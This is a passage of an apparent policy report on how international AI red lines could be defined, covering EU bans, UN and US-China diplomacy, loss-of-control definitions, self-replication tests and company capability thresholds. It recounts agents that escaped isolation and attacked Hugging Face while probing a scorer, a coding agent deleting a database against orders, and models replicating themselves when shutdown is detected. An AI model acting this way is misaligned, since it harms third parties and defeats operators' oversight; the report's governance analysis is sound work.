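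Making the ban on inferring emotions more precise also narrowed it. The Commission limited it to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The ban's own wording does not include this condition, which the Commission took from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. As a result, the ban does not cover an employer whose software searches staff emails for resentment, though the employees might feel as closely watched as if the software had studied their faces. Other EU laws may still protect them. A negotiator who asks for an exact definition should expect it to exclude some cases that the vague wording seemed to cover.

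The EU also had institutions that no worldwide treaty on AI has. The Act required the Commission to write guidelines on the bans, which national authorities enforce. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's interpretation. Legislators could therefore accept general wording, knowing that the Commission would clarify it and the Court would settle disputes.

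Article 5 is a limited model for the red lines that most concern IDAIS. All eight of the original bans cover uses of AI, and the Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The EU deals with loss of control in a separate Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission could also draw its Article 5 examples from existing call centres, schools and shops, whereas anyone writing 20 paired examples for "loss of control" would have to invent most of them.

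### National law bans uses

Other countries have less experience than the EU with this kind of drafting, and most of it also concerns uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in 20 places, including the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. By "middle powers" they mean jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models but whose markets or rules still have influence, which excludes the United States and China. They found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

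Their other figures suggest that even the use-based rules offer few ready definitions. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they counted are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and the existing definitions tend to appear in guidance and strategy papers, where a mistake has few consequences. They found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. The study is a working paper whose dataset the team is still revising, and one of the five researchers works at The Future Society, which helped to launch the Global Call. Still, a campaigner for capability limits would hardly welcome the finding that governments have so few of them.

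International discussions focus more on what AI systems can do than on what they are used for. Three of the five Beijing lines concern abilities, the Seoul ministers named abilities, and the Call's examples include systems that can replicate themselves. This makes a common definition harder to agree on in practice. A justice ministry that has banned social scoring has lawyers who know how to describe a forbidden purpose, and perhaps a regulator who has handled complaints, but probably nobody who has written a legal test for what a model can do. Four in five of the governance bodies in the study received their mandates before general-purpose AI arrived, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

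A shared definition is useful for a use-based red line but close to essential for a capability-based one. If Brazil and Japan define "mass surveillance" differently, a company can sell the same model in both countries and forbid different uses in its contracts. Schwab and colleagues report a similar argument about the EU AI Act, that a developer can leave the trained model unchanged and vary only the documentation between markets at little cost. A limit on the model's abilities is much harder to vary by country. A developer that faces two definitions of "able to replicate" must train to the stricter one, build two models or leave one of the markets.

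Some researchers conclude that middle powers should focus on regulating how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy researcher Anton Leicht's argument that no international instrument can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He therefore sees governing how people deploy models as the practical option. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that a use-based ban is enforced only after harm has occurred. That delay may be tolerable when the harm is an unfair credit score, but it makes such a ban a poor safeguard against an engineered pathogen.

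Delegates could try to narrow the gap by defining red lines by use instead of capability. A ban on systems that can replicate could become a ban on deliberately releasing software that spreads to other people's computers without permission. Many countries' computer misuse laws already prohibit something similar, so the definition would be fairly easy to agree on. But it would not cover the case the Beijing signatories had in mind, in which a system spreads without anyone intending it to.

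A treaty can also let each country decide which uses of AI to ban. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in 2024. It requires its parties to assess whether they need to ban uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not list any such uses. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, and according to Schwab and colleagues, none of them were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

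### What the UN's scientists and diplomats delivered in 2026

The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider membership. Its 40 experts, all serving in a personal capacity, include two each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Their preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, was the first chance to see whether such a group would supply material for definitions of red lines.

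In the United Nations report, the Panel warns about loss of control but does not define it. Its members write that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as these systems gain more freedom to act, and that existing oversight does not reliably catch systems that recognise a test or hide their intentions. They define deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's "knowledge, plans or capabilities", but "systematically" is as open to interpretation as "consistently" in the Beijing line.

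The Panel's comments on human oversight may be more useful to drafters. Its members observe that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations for "intervention, reversibility and accountability". For these, an inspector could check whether a person was able to step in, whether anyone could undo what the system had done, and who was answerable for it. The Panel also wants testers to assess the whole deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, as Jackson and colleagues do. This would help to settle which systems the line covers, the first part of a definition.

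All four of the scientists' and campaigners' lists include weapons of mass destruction, but there is limited evidence about when AI makes their development or use likely. The Panel gives the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors as an example of an area where it cannot draw confident conclusions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. A drafter could still forbid assistance with such weapons outright, but would struggle to say how much assistance is enough to matter.

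The Panel calls this general difficulty an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow. At the launch, António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The risk of acting too late is a good reason to adopt some red lines before the science is complete, but it does not help anyone choose their wording. Governments will also need a way to change these early lines as the evidence improves.

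The General Assembly limited the Panel to non-military matters, so it cannot examine the Biden–Xi commitment, autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The Panel's members describe their work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The briefs it has named so far cover subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. They do not include the brief on red lines that the Call's organisers proposed, although the Panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

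Guterres used the phrase "red lines" five days later, when he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, but he applied it to uses of AI, which was not what the Beijing scientists had in mind. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that AI must never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination", and that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, machines may inform but humans must decide. He discussed the most advanced models separately, under safety, where he asked for common baselines and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and he did not call for a ban on any ability.

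His most exact proposal was a pledge by companies not to let their AI generate sexual images of children. Many countries already define such images in criminal law, and an investigator can examine the output, so most of the definition already exists. The phrase "entrench discrimination" has no comparable basis for a definition. If a bank's software refuses more loans in poor districts, the bank could say it is measuring credit risk, while critics could call the same result discrimination.

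Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The diplomats who chaired it, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, later published a summary with four areas of emerging convergence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI has both promise and wide-ranging implications; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout a system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions red lines, and hardly any government would object to them, because they do not require any government to stop doing anything.

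Red lines did come up at meetings around the Dialogue. *Governing AI Together*, by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, describes a session on putting them into practice. Participants argued for prohibitions or moratoriums on AI that is incompatible with human rights and dignity, and said drafters should rely on the knowledge of affected communities. That advice makes sense for surveillance or welfare decisions, where the people affected know things that engineers do not. It helps less in deciding when a model has become too capable of copying itself. By July 2026, people in Geneva were using "red lines" for two sets of prohibitions that need different experts.

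### Washington, Beijing and the word "superintelligence"

The United States and China, which host almost all the leading AI developers, disagree about where these talks should happen. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China prefers the UN and new multilateral institutions. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Guterres praised the 2023 initiative in remarks he gave in Shanghai in July 2026, which the UN published as *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*.

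China is more open to a treaty than the United States, but it is not much closer to defining a red line. The phrase "always under human control" does not define control, and the party journal's essay suggests that Chinese officials may read the phrase broadly. A government can also support the UN's role mainly because it wants wider access to the technology. Neither country has published a list of AI abilities that it would agree to forbid itself.

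Even so, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement a day later, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Americans said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

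This may just be diplomatic politeness, but the name could affect what the talks cover. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people across most fields, so a dialogue about it would naturally turn to loss of control. If the subject is AI in general, the talks could also take up chip exports, which the two governments have openly argued about for years, leaving less time for red lines.

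The incident channel might produce a definition sooner than the dialogue does, because officials cannot report incidents without deciding what counts as one. Schwab and colleagues mention 19 events that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten test runs. Washington and Beijing could each mark which of the 19 they would expect the other to report. A duty to report is much less demanding than a prohibition, since a state can report an event without admitting that it broke a rule. Reporting would still require a shared description of the event, which drafters could later reuse in a red line.

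At home, the Trump administration has relied on promises by companies. On 29 September 2026, four days after the summit announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories describe it as "morally binding", a phrase that NDTV Profit attributes to Trump.

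Outside auditors would improve on the Seoul commitments, under which companies largely judged themselves. But if each company writes its own controls, auditors can only check whether it follows them, and two companies with very different limits could both pass. Common thresholds would let auditors check every company against the same limits.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

Barring a surprise, the Global Call for AI Red Lines will miss its deadline of the end of 2026. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres was still urging countries in late November to put safeguards in place within a year, which would mean the end of 2027 even if every government agreed at once. The Panel's first full report is also due in 2027, and the Global Dialogue next meets in May of that year, in New York.

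The new date is also open to doubt. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities. Guterres had also set a 2026 deadline for opening negotiations on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for well over a decade. On 21 November, states gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

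## Can "loss of control" be defined so that a crossing would be recognised?

Delegates to talks on AI red lines will have existing definitions of loss of control to draw on. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared these in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found no consensus. They also looked to older industries but found little help. In car safety, loss of control can mean that a vehicle turns away from its driver's intended path. In nuclear safety, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

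Published definitions of AI "loss of control" differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

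Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

| | Bengio and colleagues | EU Code of Practice | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
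|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be harm? | No | No | Yes, or at least consequences that could be catastrophic | Yes, even for Deviation |
| Must it be irreversible? | Nearly: regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | No | No | Only for the strict degree |
| Does one escaped agent count? | Only if recapturing it would be extremely costly or impossible | Yes | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic | Depends on the damage |
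| Does gradual dependence on AI count? | No, a footnote sets it aside | Unclear | Probably not | No, outside the study's scope |

### How bad, and how permanent?

The Code's definition is the broadest of the four. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that erased a company's production database after its users had told it not to change anything. The incident arguably fits the Code's definition, because the users could not reliably direct the system. It does not fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because people could easily stop the system afterwards. Bengio and colleagues explicitly separate unwanted behaviour of this kind, which already happens, from loss of control, which they treat as hypothetical. A treaty that prohibited loss of control as the Code defines it might outlaw most AI systems on sale, since all of them sometimes ignore instructions.

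The *International AI Safety Report* is a likelier starting point for a treaty, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert advisers. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. But even this report's definition of loss of control has changed, from "no clear path to regaining control" in the 2025 edition to the test of cost in the 2026 edition.

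The change would matter if a system had spread through every data centre in a country and engineers knew they could remove it by switching all the data centres off for a week. This would not be a loss of control under the 2025 wording, because the engineers would have a clear path to regaining it, but it would be under the 2026 wording, because that path would be extremely expensive. The new wording is probably better for drafters, since officials can estimate a cost more easily than they can judge whether a path is clear, but drafters would still need to put a figure on "extremely".

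Either wording makes a poor trigger for enforcement. An inspector will usually learn that control can't be regained only after people have tried and failed, and by then the prohibition has failed to prevent the loss. RAND's definition has a milder form of the same problem because it applies only after there are consequences. It also depends heavily on how "potentially" is read, since almost any failure of an AI system connected to a power grid could be catastrophic in theory. Somani and colleagues themselves found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response, and they urge governments to agree on a shared definition.

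Stix and colleagues come closest to supplying a number. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and could estimate the economic damage for 12 of them. They put the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They based this on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which set $1 billion as the threshold for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted the figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would have put the boundary ten times lower. The 12 scenarios do not help to place the boundary, because the smallest damage estimate is about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues caution that none of their boundaries are exact.

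Their scheme also misses the case that matters most for a red line on self-replication. It is supposed to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but they use the same damage estimate for both. That is reasonable for a war or a pandemic, but not for an agent that copies itself onto thousands of home computers, does no damage and resists every attempt to remove it. Such an agent fits neither category, because it does too little harm to count as Bounded loss of control and is too hard to contain to count as Deviation.

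### When nothing escapes

The definitions help least with gradual dependence on AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) count gradual disempowerment as one route to loss of control, along with sudden routes in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's reach. Bengio and colleagues call dependence "passive" loss of control and leave it to their chapter on human autonomy.

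Suppose a grid operator has let an AI system balance supply and demand for ten years and no longer employs anyone who can do it by hand. The system follows every instruction, but switching it off would black out the country. The Code, read literally, might cover this case, because in practice people have lost the ability to shut the system down. Chinese delegates might also want to include it, judging by the party journal's broad idea of human control.

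There is a good case for dealing with dependence in a separate agreement, because it builds up over years without any event that an inspector could recognise. But negotiators would have to state in the text that it is excluded, or some of them will believe they have banned it.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, gives a definition much better suited to recognising an event. An operator loses control when an agent takes an action that the operator has not authorised, the action changes something that outsiders can observe, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden plans and attempts that a safeguard blocks do not count. The verdict depends on records of what happened, so nobody has to work out what the agent intended or believe its account.

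This definition sets no minimum level of harm. An agent that saves a file in the wrong folder meets all three conditions if its operator authorised only the right folder. The definition also depends on the operator having said clearly what the agent may do, so a careless operator who authorises everything can never lose control under it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows what these differences mean in practice. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

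METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to METR to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked.

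| Definition | Did OpenAI lose control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary* | Yes | Unauthorised actions affected another company's systems, and no safeguard stopped them in time |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on a natural reading | OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents |
| Somani and colleagues | Disputed | Oversight failed, but people can disagree about whether the consequences could have been catastrophic |
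| Stix and colleagues | Only a Deviation, unless the losses reached about $1.4 billion | The damage decides the degree |
| Bengio and colleagues | Probably not | OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them |

Governments could agree on all the facts and still choose whether to call this a violation or a laboratory accident. An American official defending OpenAI would quote Bengio and colleagues, while a foreign critic would quote the Code.

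None of the definitions measures how long a developer takes to notice an unauthorised action. In this incident, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it had ended. A developer who can shut down an agent but does not know that it is attacking anyone has only limited control. A treaty could set one limit on the time between an unauthorised action and its detection, and another on the time between detection and shutdown. Investigators could determine both times from the logs.

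The strictest definition would probably have given the earliest warning. By the definition in *The Missing Boundary*, OpenAI may have lost control when the first agent posted on the unsanctioned board, before any agent attacked Hugging Face. But an inspector who treated every such message as a violation would also face many false alarms. Whether the attack itself counts as loss of control also depends on the test's instructions, because the agents had permission to attack something. OpenAI would have to show exactly which targets it had allowed.

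### The self-replication dispute

Researchers have already disagreed about whether AI systems have crossed a red line on self-replication, even though a specific event like this should be easier to recognise than loss of control in general.

The dispute began in December 2024 at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) announced that two AI systems had crossed this line by replicating themselves. They counted a replication as successful if, without human interference, a running system created a separate copy with the same functions and the copy kept running.

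Each system combined an openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a program that let the model make plans, type commands into a computer and read the results. Pan and colleagues started the system in the folder that held its own code and weights, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and then left it alone. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of its ten trials and the Llama system in five of its ten, and neither refused in any trial.

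This was not trivial for the models of the time. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and a system had to identify its own components before it could copy them. In three trials the Llama system failed to find a way to replicate. It sometimes started a dummy server and treated that as its model. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a suspected conflict between programs.

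Pan and colleagues then tested two more alarming versions of the task. In one, they added code that detected an attempt to shut the system down and ordered the system to replicate before it stopped. In the other, they told the system to pass the order to replicate on to its copy. They report successes in both, but *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that they don't seem to give success rates for them.

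Much of the criticism of *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) was about how little the systems had done on their own. BGR, a technology news site, stressed that the models had copied themselves when told to, and that nobody had yet reviewed the paper. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Joseph Miller objected that the system had only copied some files and run a script on a machine it already had access to, and that it would need to find new computers to spread like a virus. Greg Colbourn replied to such doubts by arguing that the path to escape was nearly complete, because other researchers had seen a model try to copy itself out of its developer's reach and the Fudan systems could copy themselves when warned of a shutdown.

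Colbourn's argument combines one model's attempt with another model's ability, so it supports concern about future systems more than a claim about either of these. Miller's objection is stronger but incomplete. Pan and colleagues had first run the experiment on two machines connected by a local network, and the system had copied itself from one to the other. But the researchers had supplied both machines, so the system never had to obtain one.

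The Fudan result also conflicted with what the largest developers had reported. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI and Google had given their own, more capable models the lowest risk level for self-replication. The testers were probably measuring different things, since weaker models would not be expected to be more dangerous than stronger ones. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up paper from the Fudan group, similarly argues that earlier evaluators had tested separate skills, while the Fudan experiment was the first to test the whole task from end to end. But the Fudan task was also easier, because the systems didn't need to earn money, pass an identity check or hide from anyone.

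### Splitting the ability into parts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the harder version with RepliBench, a set of tests that divides it into four parts. A system has to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new computers and keep the copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks.

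AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Much more capable models have come out since, so scores on the same tests would probably be higher today.

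Unlike the Fudan result, RepliBench shows which step is missing, but a model's average score on it would make a bad red line. A model that scores 90 per cent on two parts, 60 on another and zero on the last averages 60 per cent but has no chance of replicating. A model that scores 60 per cent on every part has the same average, but it would complete the whole sequence about 13 per cent of the time if the steps were independent. A drafter would have to set a minimum for each part or, better, test the whole sequence in realistic conditions. Even then, as AISI cautions, a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try to do so unprompted.

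AISI adds to the confusion by defining self-replication, in the same report, as models creating copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". None of the Fudan trials would meet this definition, because each began with an instruction.

| What "self-replication" could mean | Did the Fudan systems do it? |
|---|---|
| Starting a second copy on the same machine, on instruction | Yes, in 14 of 20 trials |
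| Copying itself to another machine that the researchers supplied | Yes, in the first experiments |
| Obtaining a new machine and copying itself there | Not tested |
| Keeping the copy running while people try to remove it | Not tested |
| Doing any of this without an instruction | Not tested |

Nobody had said which row of the table was the red line, so everyone could choose their own. Pan and colleagues could announce a historic crossing, the developers could report the lowest level of risk, and a critic could dismiss the paper as a script that copies files. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a web page that collects reactions to the Fudan research, quotes the news site Live Science as saying that AI had crossed a critical "red line". Readers could easily have thought this meant the last row, when the evidence concerned the first two.

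The dispute usefully drew attention to a real ability and may have encouraged more careful tests. The same vagueness would be far more harmful in a treaty. A government looking for a reason to accuse a rival, or to leave the agreement, could point to an experiment like this one. After a few such accusations, officials might take less notice of a real crossing.

### Self-improvement

Self-improvement is harder to define because it may not involve a recognisable event. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what they thought of red lines on AI systems that automate AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits.

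Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, while almost all favoured transparency measures. Field and colleagues had defined a red line for them as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. That response need not be a ban, so an outright ban might have had even less support.

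The study had only 25 participants, so it is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many believe them. About one in seven of the people invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts. One participant, a professor from China, said people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, was impossible or years away. If that impression is right, Chinese negotiators may see little reason to make concessions for this red line.

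A forecasting researcher complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry well, but nobody can measure such improvement. One participant noted that even compiler optimisation, in which ordinary software makes a program run faster, might count. A ban on reaching a certain benchmark score would be easy to check, but a model could reach that score and be useless at research, or fall short and still be very good at it.

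The participants' suggestions for milestones have this problem. Several drew on METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, and one mentioned tasks that take a person 40 hours. That would be a clear threshold, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Another participant proposed watching for AI that makes researchers ten times more productive. Two companies could measure productivity very differently, and neither would want to report the higher figure.

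A rule can still work when it drifts from its purpose, as the drink-driving limit shows. But while drivers can't lower their blood alcohol without becoming more sober, a developer can train a model to score just under a benchmark and leave its research skills intact. A numerical line on self-improvement would therefore need frequent revision, and testers would have to keep some of the tasks secret.

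Timing is also difficult. One participant argued that setting a line too early would hold back useful research, and setting it too late would make it useless. Another expected the change to be gradual, as did the participants in Athens. For now, a reporting duty looks more achievable than a ban. Companies would have to report how much of their AI research their AI systems carry out.

Field and colleagues also show, unintentionally, how easily wording changes whether a system counts as having crossed a red line. They quote the Beijing scientists' line as forbidding AI to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval", but the original also requires human assistance. The Fudan systems crossed the original line because nobody had helped them, though they complied with the shortened version because a person had ordered every copy.

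### Drafting a line that could be tested

"No self-replication without human approval" can be made much more exact. The version below takes its idea of a working copy from Pan and colleagues and its focus on observable effects from *The Missing Boundary*. The numbers are illustrative, and negotiators would have to choose their own.

| Part of the definition | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| System | Any AI system that can run commands on a computer, including its tools and instructions |
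| Event | The system copies its weights and program to a computer that is not on the operator's approved list, no person carries out any of the steps, and the copy completes a standard task while the original is switched off |
| Test | Before release, 200 long jobs in a closed network that contains unlisted computers. In some jobs the system learns that it will soon be shut down. No tester asks it to copy itself, and one working copy is a failure. After release, logs or recovered files that show the same event |
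| Who must obey | The company or public body that runs the system |
| Consequence | The operator stops every copy, reports the event within 24 hours and keeps the system offline until outside testers have repeated the test |

A named person signs the approved list before a job starts, and the list may contain only computers that the operator has a right to use. Inspectors then only have to compare the location of a copy with the list. They do not have to decide whether someone approved that particular copy, or whether the system understood that it lacked permission.

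Under this draft, the Fudan trials did not cross the line, because the researchers owned the machines and ordered the copying. Cloud software that starts extra copies on listed servers when demand rises does not cross it either. The attack on Hugging Face would have crossed it only if agents had set up working copies of themselves on computers that OpenAI had not approved.

Passing the test would not show that a system is safe. If it makes no copies in 200 jobs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would make copies in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of similar jobs. A system that does millions of jobs could still make thousands of copies. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

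The draft bans conduct but does not restrict ability. A system that would copy itself for a criminal complies as long as it never copies itself without being asked. If the criminal steals the weights and runs the system, the criminal becomes the operator and will not keep a list. Only limiting the ability itself or securing the weights would protect against this, and that would require a different rule.

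An agent can also multiply without copying any weights, by having its developer's servers start more agents. Every computer involved is on the list, so a swarm much larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face would be legal. A cap on the number of agents that one agent may start would be easy to add. It would be harder to deal with a manager who signs whatever list arrives, or who approves an entire cloud provider to save time.

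The draft's largest omission is that it would permit a system to train a new and better model, because the system would not be copying itself. The Beijing line forbids training such a successor. To close the gap, drafters would need an agreed way to decide whether one model is as capable as another.

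## Can a "critical capability" be given a threshold that different testers would apply alike?

The largest AI companies already have their own capability thresholds. In Seoul they promised to publish thresholds, but did not commit to using the same ones. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines regard the companies' thresholds as early versions of red lines on behaviour, but say the definitions of critical capabilities still need harmonising and strengthening. One obstacle is that the companies mean different things by "critical".

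### What the companies count as critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion are far lower.

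| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |

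The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels. Each is the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route if nobody added safeguards. The route doesn't have to be new, so Google's "critical" is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Under the September 2025 version, a model met the cyber threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

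Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. It has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark risks it classes as intolerable.

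| Framework | Lower level | Higher level | What follows at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | Tracked | Critical | Secure the model's weights; add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | New chemical or biological weapons | Stronger safeguards, but no general promise to pause |
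| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line | Red line | Suspend development or deployment |

In September 2026, OpenAI placed the model GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber. The model would have had a different status at other companies. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, its hacking skills would not have crossed any formal threshold. At Google, they would very probably have reached the critical level, but the company could have kept developing the model and using it internally before safeguards against misuse were ready.

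The same thing can happen in biology. A model might guide a beginner through making a known toxin that could kill a few dozen people. This fits OpenAI's wording for High, because the model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers only those with serious potential for catastrophic damage, so the model would probably fall below it. An OpenAI employee could also argue that the model is not High, since a few dozen deaths fall well short of the company's definition of severe harm.

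The companies also differ on what they compare a model with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a model can exceed the threshold even if free rival models are just as helpful. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold for misuse, it counts the added risk as low if other public models are equally capable and poorly protected. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. These clauses make commercial sense, but in a treaty they would allow one party's violation to excuse another's.

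Self-replication, the first of the Beijing scientists' red lines, has no threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI lists it for further research because the company considers its own account of the danger too undeveloped.

### From a harm to a cut-off

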